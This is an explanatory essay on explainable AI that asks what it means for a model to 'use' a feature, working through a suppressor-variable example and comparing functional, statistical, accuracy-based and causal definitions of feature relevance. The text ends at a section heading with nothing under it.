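# What it means for a model to use a feature or base its decision on it

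## The question and the example behind it

A machine learning model takes in measurements and returns a prediction. A hospital's model, for example, might take in a patient's age and earlier illnesses and return the chance that the patient will die in intensive care. People who build, buy or regulate such models ask which measurements a model "uses" or "bases its decision on", and both phrases seem clear without a definition. Much of explainable artificial intelligence, the research field that tries to make models understandable to people, consists of methods for answering such questions.

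In *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues describe a model that is simple enough to check by hand, but for which it is unclear whether the model "uses" a feature or "bases its decision" on it. In the simplest version, Y and X2 are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A third quantity is X1 = Y − X2. The model receives X1 and X2 and predicts Y by computing f = x1 + x2. There are four possible cases, each with probability one quarter.

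| Y | X2 | X1 = Y − X2 | Output x1 + x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The last column repeats the first because x1 + x2 = (Y − X2) + X2 = Y, so the model is always right. Its output is also independent of X2. In the two cases where X2 is +1, the output is +1 once and −1 once, and the same is true where X2 is −1. Someone who saw only the outputs could therefore guess X2 no better than chance. Yet x2 has a weight of 1 in the formula, just like x1.

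The formula also needs X2. A model that received only X2 would be right 50% of the time, since X2 has no connection with Y. A model that received only X1 could identify Y with certainty in half the population, where X1 is +2 (so Y is +1) or −2 (so Y is −1). In the other half X1 is 0 and Y can be either, so the model has to guess. Its best accuracy is ½ · 100% + ½ · 50% = 75%. With both features the accuracy is 100%. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern for any noise signal in place of X2. The noise alone is no better than chance, the contaminated measurement alone is of limited use, and the two together recover the target perfectly.

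X2 can add 25 points of accuracy even though it carries no information about Y on its own, because the two are independent over the whole population but not once X1 is known. When X1 = 0, X2 always equals Y. These cases are exactly the half in which X1 alone doesn't determine Y, so adding X2 settles them.

### The terms, applied to the example

A *feature* is one measured quantity that a model receives, here X1 or X2. (Capital letters stand for quantities that vary over a population, and small letters for their values in a single case.) The *target* is the real-world quantity that the model's builders want it to predict, here Y, and the *output* is what the model returns. The target and the output are different things, although they always agree in the example. Y would have the same value if nobody had built the model, whereas the model computes its output from x1 and x2.

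The model is a *function*, a rule that gives one output for each combination of inputs, including combinations that never occur. No case in the table has X1 = +2 together with X2 = +1, but the function's value there is 3. A function depends on an input if changing that input, while holding the others fixed, changes the output for at least one setting. We can tell from the formula alone that this function depends on x2, because moving x2 from +1 to −1 while holding x1 at 0 changes the output from +1 to −1.

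Two quantities are *statistically independent* in a population if knowing the value of one gives no information about the other. The table shows that X2 is independent of both Y and the output. But X2 and the output would not be independent in a different population, such as one where X1 was a separate coin toss instead of Y − X2. The same formula would then return 2, 0 or −2, and an output of 2 would mean that X2 was +1.

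An *intervention* sets a quantity to a chosen value from outside, whereas an observer only records the value it already has. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe intervening as cutting the quantity off from its usual causes. Observing that X2 is +1 picks out the first and third rows of the table, while intervening makes X2 equal to +1 in a case where it would have been −1. Someone could overwrite the number on its way into the model, which leaves X1 alone, or change X2 in the world before X1 takes its value, which changes X1 too.

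An *importance score* is a number that a method assigns to a feature to measure how much the feature matters to a model or to one output. The simplest score for a formula like x1 + x2 is the size of the weight, which is 1 for both features. Another is how much accuracy the best model loses without the feature, which is 50 points for X1 and 25 for X2. A third is how far accuracy exceeds chance when using the feature alone, which is 25 points for X1 and 0 for X2. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue that scores like these measure different things and that no single definition of importance is the correct one.

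### Suppressors

X2 is a *suppressor*, a feature that is independent of the target but still improves prediction because it helps remove noise from another feature. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, trace the idea to Paul Horst, who explored it in educational research in 1941. They also show with a formula where the improvement comes from. Let r be the correlation between the target and the informative feature, and q the correlation between the two features. If the suppressor is uncorrelated with the target, the informative feature alone explains a share r² of the target's variance, while a linear model with both features explains r²/(1 − q²), which is larger whenever the features are correlated. In the example r² and q² are both ½, so the explained share rises from ½ to ½/(1 − ½) = 1.

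Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a reading combines variation relevant to the disease with variation due to age. A model that also receives the patient's age can correct for the age-related variation and base its prediction on what remains. Age therefore improves the prediction, although age alone would not help predict the disease.

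Martin and Haufe give a similar example with numbers, in which a patient who should have fasted eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simplified equation, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. If the reading is 125 and the patient ate nothing, diabetes accounts for the whole excess over 85. If the patient ate 100 units, breakfast accounts for all of it. For a given glucose reading, a good model will therefore correctly lower its estimate of diabetes as the carbohydrate figure rises, even though one breakfast has no bearing on whether the patient has diabetes.

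Writers disagree about exactly what counts as a suppressor. Tu and colleagues note that, under wider definitions, a feature can correlate with the target and still be a suppressor. Martin and Haufe find that the definitions in the literature partly contradict each other, and their own causal definition also admits informative features. The narrow definition, which requires full independence from the target, is the one that makes the word "use" difficult to apply, since under a wider definition a model might count as using a suppressor simply because the feature is informative.

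### Two first reactions

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues write that examples like this one call into question what it means for a model to be "using a feature" or "basing its decision on a feature". The remark appears both in the version they posted in September 2024 and in the revision that a journal published in April 2026. They do not define either phrase. They conclude that researchers should formally state which question an explanation is to answer before designing a method for it.

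Many readers will find the doubt exaggerated because the formula contains X2. A stronger reason to say that the model uses X2 is that, in the example, X2 makes a difference both to the output when x1 stays fixed and to the accuracy anyone can reach. Appearing in the formula is not enough, since x1 + x2 − x2 contains x2 but does not depend on it. Researchers close to Haufe also talk of models using suppressors. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), which Haufe co-authored, says that optimal models must "utilise" suppressors to clean up informative features. Haufe and colleagues also write, without scare quotes, of a developer who wants to find all the features "actually used by the model" in order to drop the rest. It would be a mistake for that developer to drop X2 on the ground that the model did not use it.

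The opposite reaction is that the model only removes X2. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, consider the example with the signs reversed, so that the noise is added to the first feature and the model subtracts it. They observe that the second feature contains only noise, none of which remains in the result, even though the equal weights suggest equal contributions. On this view, it is perverse to say that a decision rests on something the model has removed from it. Haufe and colleagues lean this way for sensitive features such as gender or race. They write that a high importance score for such a feature does not necessarily mean that the model "uses" it, since the model may just be removing related variation from other features.

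But the model removes the noise through the value of x2, and when x1 is 0, that value alone determines whether the output is +1 or −1. The removal reading also makes use depend on the population. If the same model is given two independent coin tosses, x2 no longer cancels anything, so on this reading the model now uses a feature it did not use before, although nobody has altered it. Someone with the first reaction will see this as a reason to reject the removal reading. Haufe and colleagues accept the consequence. They argue that the same weights cancel noise in one population and add up separate pieces of evidence in another, and that nobody can interpret even a simple model without knowing about the data it was built on. Both sides agree on every number in the table but disagree about whether "use" describes the rule alone or the rule together with the population it is applied to.

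### What depends on the answer

For someone debugging a model, the two readings can lead to opposite repairs. Clark and colleagues describe medical models that rely on chest tubes or the markers of portable X-ray machines instead of signs of the disease itself. Such a model performs poorly where tubes and markers no longer correlate with the disease, and the sensible repair is to stop it from relying on them. Suppression, by contrast, often helps a model. A watermark that overlaps the object in a photograph may carry no information about what the object is, but an optimal model might still draw on the watermark to subtract it from the picture. An engineer who learns only that the model uses the watermark cannot tell which situation applies. In the running example, deleting X2 as a suspicious feature would lower accuracy by 25 points without fixing anything.

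In science, the danger is a false discovery. The running example comes from brain research. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a hypothetical sensor that records a brain signal mixed with the patient's heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. The best linear model subtracts the second from the first, with equally strong weights on both. The weights are even more misleading in the paper's constructed data. There, the first channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the experimental condition and the second 0.04, but the optimal combination reached 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. These are the right weights for a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, but a surgeon who used them to locate the source of the signal might cut into the wrong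 tissue and miss the right one. A milder error of the same kind in the breakfast case would be to conclude that a heavy breakfast protects against diabetes.

The question is most contested in discrimination audits. Haufe and colleagues write that if a hiring model gives weight to sex or race, an auditor still has to find out whether the model uses that attribute to predict how well people work or to remove the attribute's influence from its output. The running example can illustrate the second case. Let Y be how well an applicant would do the job, let X2 be membership of one of two groups, and let X1 be the score on a test that underrates one group and overrates the other. The model corrects for the test's bias. It recommends half of each group, and every recommendation is correct, so an auditor who compares the groups' success rates finds no difference. A second auditor compares two applicants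 who both scored 0 on the test and finds that the model recommends one and rejects the other, though their files differ only in group.

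## Definitions of use and the cases that separate them

The two auditors of the hiring model measured different quantities, which correspond to different definitions of use. Raskutti and colleagues collect the main definitions and state each one as a condition under which a feature is irrelevant. Under each definition, a model uses the feature when the condition fails. This avoids the harder question of how much a feature matters, because zero importance means the same thing on any scale. In the formulas below, Xj is the feature in question and X−j is all the other features.

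### Dependence of the function

The simplest definition concerns only the model's function. A feature is irrelevant if some function g of the other features gives the same output for every input:

f(x) = g(x−j) for all x.

A model f has no functional dependence on feature j if f(x) = f(x′) for every pair of inputs that differ only in feature j. This definition involves no data. The model in the running example does depend on X2, so it uses X2 in this sense.

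Two narrower versions concern a single input x. A feature is locally irrelevant if the condition holds for all inputs in some neighbourhood of x. It is pointwise irrelevant if the slope of the output with respect to that feature, ∂f/∂xj, is zero at x. For smooth functions, irrelevance everywhere implies local irrelevance, which implies pointwise irrelevance, but neither converse is true. If a model returns 1 for anyone over 65 and 0 for everyone else, it depends only on age, yet age is locally irrelevant for a patient of 40 because small changes in age leave the output at 0. The function x² has zero slope at x = 0, but every move away from 0 changes its value, so x is pointwise but not locally irrelevant there. A feature with only two values has no nearby values, so the natural counterpart is to flip it while holding the other features fixed.

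The pointwise definition can give odd results. Raskutti and colleagues took a small network that recognises handwritten digits and computed the slope for every pixel in ten images of a zero. On the images that the network classified correctly, the slopes were all close to zero, because the network was so confident that a small change to any pixel barely changed its output. The pointwise definition therefore implies that the network used almost none of the pixels in those images, even though it classified them correctly.

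### Dependence in the population

The remaining definitions need a population as well as a function. A feature is *marginally* irrelevant if it is independent of the target, which Raskutti and colleagues write as

I(Xj; Y) = 0.

Here I is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the running example, X2 carries 0 bits about Y, while X1 carries half a bit, because knowing X1 removes all uncertainty about Y in half the population and none in the other half.

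A feature is *conditionally* irrelevant if it adds nothing once all the other features are known:

I(Xj; Y | X−j) = 0.

X2 now carries half a bit, because it determines Y in the half of the population where X1 is 0. X1 carries a full bit, because X2 alone gives no information about Y. The total is one bit whichever feature comes first, but the order changes how that bit is split. If X1 comes first, each feature contributes half a bit, and if X2 comes first, it contributes nothing and X1 contributes the whole bit.

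The third definition in this group concerns accuracy. Withhold the feature, fit the best model that can do without it, and compare the losses:

R*−j − R* = 0.

R* is the lowest expected loss that any model in a chosen class can reach with all the features, and R*−j is the lowest without feature j. If loss is the share of wrong answers, the difference between them is 25 percentage points for X2 and 50 for X1. This difference depends on the class of models and the measure of loss, but not on the particular model someone has built, because both values come from the best models in the class.

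The last definition is causal. A feature is irrelevant if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of the target as it was:

P(Y | do(Xj = x)) is the same for every x,

where "do" marks an intervention. Neither feature in the running example has a causal effect on Y, since Y comes first and X1 is partly its consequence. A model that is never wrong would therefore use nothing at all. The same would be true of any model that diagnoses a disease purely from its symptoms. As Haufe and colleagues point out, treating the symptom need not affect the disease. That is worth knowing before choosing a treatment, but it is hardly a reason to deny that the model uses the symptom. (Interventions on the model's input, or on the world in order to change the output, are a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

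### Output or target

The functional definitions concern the model's output, f(X), while the others, in the form given above, concern the target, Y. Each of the two statistical definitions also has a version that uses f(X) in place of Y, and writers often switch between the two versions without saying so.

The vocabulary can encourage readers to confuse the target with the model's output. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) describes the target, Y, as "the label, or output". *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) also calls Y the output, and it calls E[Y|X], the average of the target among cases with the same features, the "prediction function". That average is a property of the population and exists whether or not anyone trains a model. Haufe and colleagues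 raise their doubt about the word "use" because the model's output is independent of the feature X2, but they formally require explanation methods to give non-zero scores only to features associated with the target.

Confusing a model's output with its target does no harm in the running example, where the two always agree, but it matters when a model is bad. Suppose that a model predicts tomorrow's rain from today's lottery numbers. Its output depends entirely on the numbers, which are unrelated to the rain. Under every definition of use that concerns the target, the model does not use the lottery numbers. Such a definition rules out a common criticism of faulty models, that they rely on something irrelevant.

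For other purposes, a feature's relation to the target matters. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) contrasts an engineer who wants to understand a model with a scientist who wants to understand a disease. If several genes are active together, they carry the same information about the disease, so the scientist should rate them equally. The engineer wants to know only about the genes that the model uses. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction between a data level and a model level. It studies the increase in a model's error when a feature's values are replaced with random draws that keep its relation to a chosen set of other variables. It proves that if the error increases, then in the data the feature is connected with the target or with other features, and in the model the output varies with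 the feature while the others stay fixed. A single score of this kind therefore mixes the engineer's question with the scientist's.

### Five more cases

**An ignored copy.** Two instruments record the same fair coin, so X1 = X2 = Y, and the model computes f = x1, which depends on x1 and not on x2. Each feature alone reveals the target, so both are marginally relevant. Given either one, the other adds nothing, and if one is removed, a new model can read the other and be just as accurate. Under the conditional and accuracy definitions, the model therefore uses neither feature, even though it reads x1. Neither instrument's reading causes Y. But the same probabilities can arise from a chain like one that Raskutti and colleagues describe, in which X sets M and M sets Y. There, all three are always equal, and X has a causal effect on Y although it adds nothing once M is known.

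**Exclusive-or.** The target is 1 if exactly one of two fair coins is 1, and the model computes the same rule. Flipping either coin always flips the output. Each coin is marginally irrelevant because it doesn't predict the target alone, but conditionally relevant because the two together determine it. Removing one lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points. Martin and Haufe make this point with the product of two coins. Their example works if the coins take the values +1 and −1, but they use 0 and 1. The product is then associated with each coin, since it is 1 half the time when the first coin is 1 and never when the first coin is 0.

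Under the definition above, X1 is causally irrelevant to the exclusive-or target Y, even if the coins really produce Y. Because X2 is still random, setting X1 to either 0 or 1 leaves Y with the same distribution, that of a fair coin. Yet flipping X1 would flip Y in every case. Raskutti and colleagues list features of this kind as causally relevant in their simulations. That fits intuition better than it fits their own definition, which compares distributions rather than individual cases.

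**"x1 or x2" when both are true.** The model and the target are both 1 if at least one of two independent fair coins, x1 and x2, is 1. Over the population, both coins are relevant in every sense. Either coin alone gives 75% accuracy, so losing the other lowers accuracy by 25 points. But when both coins are 1, flipping either one leaves the output at 1 because the other is still 1. A test that changes one feature at a time therefore finds no dependence on either coin at this input, even though each is sufficient for the output and flipping both would change it.

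**A branch that no real input reaches.** A clinic invites every patient over 65 to a check-up. Its model returns 1 for those patients and 0 for the rest, but if the recorded age is above 200, it returns x2, which is 1 for odd file numbers and 0 for even ones. The function depends on x2, because two inputs with an age of 201 can differ only in x2 and get different outputs. But no patient is that old, so the file number never changes the output for a real patient. File numbers are also unrelated to who is over 65, so X2 is irrelevant under every other definition.

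This counts as functional dependence only if impossible ages are allowed as inputs. There are good reasons to allow them, since a typing error that turns 69 into 690 would trigger the branch, and so could an attacker who knew about it. König and colleagues make a related argument for testing models on unrealistic combinations of values. They say such tests reveal more of a model's mechanism, which is highly desirable where safety is at stake.

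**Fitted terms that cancel.** Ordinary training can also make a model depend on a feature pointlessly. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five simulated features. X1, X3 and X5 are independent, X2 is X1 plus a tiny amount of noise, and X4 is X3 plus somewhat more noise. The target is X4 + X5 + X4·X5 plus noise, so it doesn't depend on X1 or X2. Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model with interaction terms on 70% of 10,000 simulated cases. The model explained 99.7% of the target's variance in the remaining cases, but it contained the terms 0.36x1 − 0.36x2, which nearly cancel because X1 and X2 are almost equal.

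X2 is almost identical to X1, so the two terms nearly cancel, leaving −0.36 times the tiny noise. The function still depends on x1, because changing x1 alone by 1 moves the output by about 0.36. When Ewald and colleagues shuffled x1 among the cases, which broke its match with x2, the predictions got worse. They also give an exact version in which X2 equals X1, the model computes x1 − x2, and Y is independent of both. The output is then always 0, the best possible prediction, but shuffling x1 raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3.

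In the table, "yes" means that the model uses the feature in that column's sense. The last four columns concern the target. In every row except the last, the output and target agree for all inputs that occur, so the marginal and conditional answers would be the same for the output. In the last row, the output does vary very slightly with X1 once the other features are known.

| Case and feature | Function, for some input | Function, at the inputs considered | Marginal | Conditional | Accuracy lost after refitting | Causal effect on target |
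|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, X1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes (50 points) | no |
| Running example, X2 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes (25 points) | no |
| Two copies, the one the model reads | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Two copies, the ignored one | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Exclusive-or, either coin | yes | yes | no | yes | yes (50 points) | no |
| "x1 or x2", either coin, both true | yes | no | yes | yes | yes (25 points) | yes |
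| Unreachable branch, X2 | yes | no (real patients) | no | no | no | no |
| Cancelling terms, X1 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

No definition in the table matches the ordinary meaning of "use" in every case. Functional dependence comes closest because it is the only one that distinguishes the copy the model reads from the copy it ignores. But it groups the suppressor with the cancelling terms, even though the suppressor adds 25 points of accuracy and the cancelling terms add none. The conditional and accuracy definitions separate those two cases, but they can classify the only feature a model reads as unused.

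The rows for X2 in the running example and for exclusive-or are the same apart from the number of points. This is a problem for the view that a model merely removes a suppressor. If independence between the output and X2 shows that the model does not use X2, then a model that computes exclusive-or uses neither of its inputs, and its output is based on nothing. The probabilities cannot justify treating exclusive-or differently on the grounds that neither coin is noise. Let Y be a secret bit, X2 a random key, and X1 the encrypted message, which is the exclusive-or of the two. A model that decrypts the message computes x1 exclusive-or x2, and X2 is now noise added to Y. Yet every combination of values is as frequent as when two coins produce Y. To tell evidence from noise here, a person has to know how the data arose, and a table of frequencies does not include that information.

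John and colleagues met the same kind of disagreement in 1994, in a case that combines exclusive-or with copies. There are five yes-or-no features, of which X4 is always the opposite of X2 and X5 the opposite of X3. The target is X1 exclusive-or X2. They applied four definitions of relevance:

| Definition | Relevant features |
|---|---|
| The feature appears in every logical formula for the target | X1 |
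| The feature is associated with the target | none |
| The feature is associated with the target and the other features taken together | all five |
| The feature adds information once the others are known | X1 |

None of these definitions gives the result a person would want, that X1 is indispensable, X2 and X4 can replace each other, and X3 and X5 are useless. John and colleagues therefore proposed two degrees of relevance. A feature is *strongly* relevant if it is relevant in the conditional sense, and *weakly* relevant if it is not but still adds information to at least one smaller set of features. In the two-instrument case, both copies are weakly relevant, which is better than calling both irrelevant. Catav and colleagues later used a similar idea to score each feature by the largest gain in predictive power it brings to any set of the others. Both proposals still treat the copy the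 model reads the same as the one it ignores, because they concern a feature's relation to the target rather than to the model.

### Why the output often shows no trace of a suppressor

The running example may look contrived because the noise cancels perfectly. In fact, ordinary methods of fitting a model produce much the same pattern. Consider linear regression by least squares, which chooses an intercept b and weights wj so as to minimise the average of (Y − f(X))². At the minimum, the derivative with respect to b and with respect to each weight must be zero, which gives

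E[Y − f(X)] = 0 and E[Xj · (Y − f(X))] = 0.

The first equation means that the errors average out to zero, and the two together mean that the errors are uncorrelated with every feature. Since the covariance of Xj with Y − f(X) is zero, it follows that

Cov(Xj, f(X)) = Cov(Xj, Y).

Each feature therefore has the same covariance with the output as with the target. If a suppressor is uncorrelated with the target, it is also uncorrelated with the output, however large its weight. In the running example, both covariances are 1 for X1 and 0 for X2.

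The equation holds exactly only in the data used for fitting, and only for plain least squares. Many practitioners add a penalty λ(w1² + w2² + …) to keep the weights small, and the covariance of Xj with the output then equals its covariance with the target minus λwj. In the running example, a penalty of λ = 0.1 changes the weights from 1 and 1 to about 0.84 and 0.76. The output becomes roughly 0.84Y − 0.08X2, so a little of the noise remains.

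A similar result covers models that are not linear. With enough data and flexibility, a model trained to minimise squared error approaches f(X) = E[Y|X]. Averaging both sides over all cases that share a value of Xj gives

E[f(X) | Xj] = E[ E[Y|X] | Xj ] = E[Y | Xj].

Martin and Haufe note that the right-hand side is the best prediction of Y from Xj alone. If Xj is independent of Y, this prediction is the constant E[Y], so the average output is the same for every value of Xj.

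A model's output can have the same average for every value of a feature without being independent of that feature. Suppose that Y is +1 or −1 with equal chance and that a measuring device works on half of all days, independently of Y. X2 is 1 when the device works and 0 when it doesn't. The reading X1 equals Y on working days and is +1 or −1 at random on the others. The prediction of Y with the lowest expected squared error is f = x1·x2, which equals X1 on working days and 0 on the others. The average output is 0 on both kinds of day, but the output itself is 0 exactly when the device is broken, so it determines X2.

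The difference can affect decisions. Suppose instead that Y is 1 for the 30% of patients who have a disease and 0 for the rest. On days when the device is broken, the model returns 0.3 for every patient. On days when the device works, the model returns 1 for the sick and 0 for the healthy, so the average output is still 0.3. A clinic that treats every patient with an output above 0.5 will treat 30% of its patients when the device works and none when it is broken, although the disease is equally common in both cases.

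These derivations weaken the case for inferring that a model does not use a feature because its output is independent of that feature. In any well-fitted model, the average output varies with a feature only as much as the average target does. A constant average therefore reflects the feature's relation to the target and the quality of the fit, and gives little evidence about what the model does with the feature. In the exclusive-or example, the average output is just as constant across the values of each coin, although the output depends on both coins.

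### When the definitions coincide

Raskutti and colleagues prove four results that connect the definitions. Each needs assumptions, and the cases above show why.

Functional and conditional dependence agree, except on inputs of probability zero, under four conditions. The first is that Y = f(X), so the function is always right. Without this condition, the two definitions disagree on the lottery model and on the example with cancelling terms. The second is that the other features never fix the value of Xj. This rules out copies. If X1 = X2 and the model computes ½x1 + ½x2, the function depends on both features, but neither adds information once the other is known. The third is that, given the other features, Xj has a positive probability density throughout its range, so the population covers that range. The fourth is that the output varies with Xj without jumps or similar irregularities. The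 proof uses slopes, and a rule such as "over 65" has zero slope everywhere except at the jump. Because the result ignores inputs of probability zero, it does not cover the clinic's branch for ages above 200.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues relax the first condition by allowing Y to equal E[Y|X] plus noise that is independent of the features. A feature then adds information about Y, given the other features, exactly when E[Y|X] depends on it. The noise must be independent because a feature might otherwise affect only the spread of Y. If X1 sets the average of Y and X2 sets its variance, then E[Y|X] depends only on X1, but X2 still carries information about how far Y is likely to fall from its average.

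Reyero Lobo and colleagues use this result to argue that conditional dependence should be the minimum requirement for any importance score, so that a feature gets zero exactly when it adds no information about Y beyond the other features. Verdinelli and Wasserman had proposed that a feature should get zero exactly when E[Y|X] does not depend on it, and they also wanted importance to be unaffected by correlations between features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that whether to remove the effect of correlations depends on the purpose. The number of rooms in a house and its floor area overlap, so someone interested in what each contributes on its own may want to discount both, while someone who only wants good price predictions may not.

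Their argument carries over from the population to a trained model only if the model learns to ignore features that add nothing. Reyero Lobo and colleagues expect this to happen, and report supporting experiments with many kinds of model. The terms 0.36x1 − 0.36x2 show that it does not always happen, even with thousands of cases and an almost perfect fit. The features there are near-copies, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues advise removing duplicates beforehand, but that does not help someone who has to describe an existing model.

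*Loss of accuracy and conditional dependence* agree if the class of models is rich enough and the measure of loss is sensitive enough. Suppose X1 is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and X2 and Y both equal X1². X2 adds no information to X1, because it can be computed from X1. But a linear model cannot square X1, so without X2 it can do no better than predict a constant. *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) gives the example of a feature that always equals 1. It carries no information by any definition, but a simple classifier with a threshold fixed at zero may need it, because the feature's weight acts as an adjustable threshold. The paper also shows that a restricted model may do best without some relevant features. If the target is "(X1 and X2) or X3", all three features are relevant, but a model restricted to a single "and" statement does best with X3 alone, at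 87.5% accuracy.

The loss has to reward a model for getting the whole distribution of Y right. Squared error rewards only the right average, so it misses a feature that affects only the spread. Accuracy can also miss features that squared error detects. In the example of the unreliable device with equally likely values of Y, always guessing that Y equals the reading is right 75% of the time. Knowing X2, whether the device works, does not improve on that, because when the device fails every guess is equally likely to be right. X2 is therefore irrelevant under accuracy but relevant under squared error, where leaving it out raises the lowest expected error from 0.5 to 0.75.

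*Marginal dependence and causal effect* agree if the feature is assigned at random, as in a clinical trial. Otherwise, a feature can be associated with the target because the target influences it, as with X1 in the running example, or because a third factor influences both. For the trial to support the claim, a value must also have the same consequences when someone sets it as when it occurs in the data, and every value the claim covers must have a chance of being assigned.

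*Conditional and marginal dependence* are linked in only one direction. If a feature is independent of all the other features and adds no information about the target once they are known, then it is also unrelated to the target on its own. Independence is needed because a duplicate of another feature adds no information but can still be informative by itself. The converse fails even for independent features. For example, the exclusive-or of two independent fair coin flips is unrelated to either flip alone, but depends on each flip once the other is known.

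Real data seldom meet these conditions. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to tell two kinds of breast tumour apart using 300 molecular measurements on 461 samples. For half of the measurements, the strongest correlation with another measurement was 0.72 or more. The model's predicted probability changed steeply with the level of the protein beta-catenin, and a method based on the function's slopes rated that protein highly, but a test for conditional dependence detected no information in it beyond what the other measurements supplied. The model's average output hardly changed with the level of one small RNA molecule, but the conditional test rated that molecule highly. Some of this disagreement may come from estimation, since the conditional test uses the data and does not examine the forest. Still, a biologist asking which molecules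 the model used would get a different list from each method, and could not tell from the lists alone which definition of use each reflected.

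## Changing the input or changing the world

An obvious way to find out whether a model uses a feature is to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Haufe and colleagues apply this test to the running example and write that interventions on X2 "would not even affect the model output", because the model is invariant to changes in X2 by construction. Yet changing x2 in the formula x1 + x2 while leaving x1 alone does change the output. Both statements are true because they concern different interventions.

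When Y and X2 are both 1, X1 is Y − X2 = 0 and the model's output is 0 + 1 = 1. If X2 changes to −1 in the world before X1 takes its value, X1 becomes 1 − (−1) = 2 and the output, 2 − 1, is still 1. If X2 stays at 1 in the world but someone changes the model's input x2 to −1, x1 is still 0 and the output becomes 0 − 1 = −1.

| | Y | X1 and X2 in the world | Numbers fed to the model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
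| No change | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| X2 changes in the world | 1 | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 | 1 |
| Only the number fed to the model changes | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and −1 | −1 |

In the other cases too, changing X2 in the world never changes the output, since the output always equals Y and Y does not depend on X2. Changing only the value of X2 in the input always changes the output by 2.

Martin and Haufe's breakfast example shows why the difference matters in practice. In a simplified version without random noise, the model corrects the glucose reading for carbohydrate and returns 1 for diabetes and 0 for no diabetes. If the nurse accurately records what a healthy patient eats, the output is 0 whether or not she has breakfast, because the correction rises with the reading. But if she eats 100 units of carbohydrate and the nurse records none, the output is 1.

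### True features and inputs

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) represents each feature twice in the causal diagram, as the true feature, which is a property of the person or object, and as the input, which is the number given to the algorithm. The two normally agree, but separating them lets us ask what the model would return if they differed.

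The first diagram shows the model in normal operation, with an arrow from each true feature to its corresponding input and from each input to the output. In the second diagram, someone has set the first two inputs to fixed values, so no arrows lead to them from the true features. The remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution.

For the running example, the diagram also needs the arrows between quantities in the world. With capital letters for true features and small letters for inputs, it looks like this:

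Y → X1 ← X2

X1 → x1 → output

X2 → x2 → output

Overwriting the input x2 removes the arrow from X2 to x2, and the new value reaches the output along only one path. Changing X2 itself removes no arrow, because none leads into X2. The change reaches the output along two paths, one through x2 and one through X1 and x1, and the two effects cancel.

When someone sets input j to a chosen value, the average output is

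E[output | do(xj)] = E[f(xj, X−j)].

The right-hand side holds input j at that value and averages over the other inputs as they occur in the population. If x2 is set to 1, x1 still averages 0, so the output averages 1. If x2 is set to −1, the output averages −1. But among cases that merely happen to have X2 = 1, the average output is 0. The only causal fact this calculation requires is that the inputs cause the output, so nobody needs to know how the true features affect one another. Janzing and colleagues use this to defend one way of computing Shapley values, a popular family of importance scores.

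*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) describes a procedure for showing how a model's output responds to changes in the world. The procedure starts from a causal model of the features and adds the output as another variable, with an arrow from each input and the function of the model being explained as its equation. An analyst then intervenes on a feature, lets the other features respond and plots the output. For X2 in the running example, the plot is a flat line for every case, whereas changing only the input gives a line with a slope of 1.

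*CAFÉ* (2025), a method for testing whether a model has "unlearned" a feature, shows how to do something similar for a single observed case. It assumes that each feature equals a function of its causes plus a residual, and keeps the residual fixed when a cause changes. In the running example, X1 equals −X2 plus a residual, which is Y. If X1 is 0 and X2 is 1, the residual must be 1, so changing X2 to −1 gives X1 = 1 + 1 = 2. An analyst who knows how X1 arises can therefore work out the effect of the change without seeing Y.

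The result depends on what X2 is. In the example of the two brain sensors, the second sensor records the heartbeat that contaminates the first. If the heart beats differently, both readings change and the subtraction still cancels the change. If the second sensor slips, which is also a change in the world, only its own reading changes, so the output changes too. Haufe and colleagues' claim holds when X2 is the disturbance itself, but it fails when X2 is a measurement of the disturbance, even if the two have always agreed. They also discuss an example in which two features carry correlated noise that the model cannot fully cancel, and write that intervening on this noise could change the output, though not in ways that track changes in Y.

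Interventions on the world can distinguish two cases with identical frequencies. When a model computes the exclusive-or of two independent coins, turning over either coin flips the output. When a model decrypts a message, choosing a different key before encryption also changes the encrypted message, and the output stays the same. Someone who thinks that a model merely removes a suppressor can therefore say that a model uses a feature only if changing that feature in the world, with everything downstream free to respond, changes the output. This version of the view does not rely on statistical independence, so it does not imply that an exclusive-or model uses nothing.

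But by this standard, a model that receives only the glucose reading uses breakfast, because eating breakfast changes its output. Oddly, a model that also receives the carbohydrate figure and corrects for it does not use breakfast, because eating breakfast then leaves its output unchanged.

### Causes with two paths

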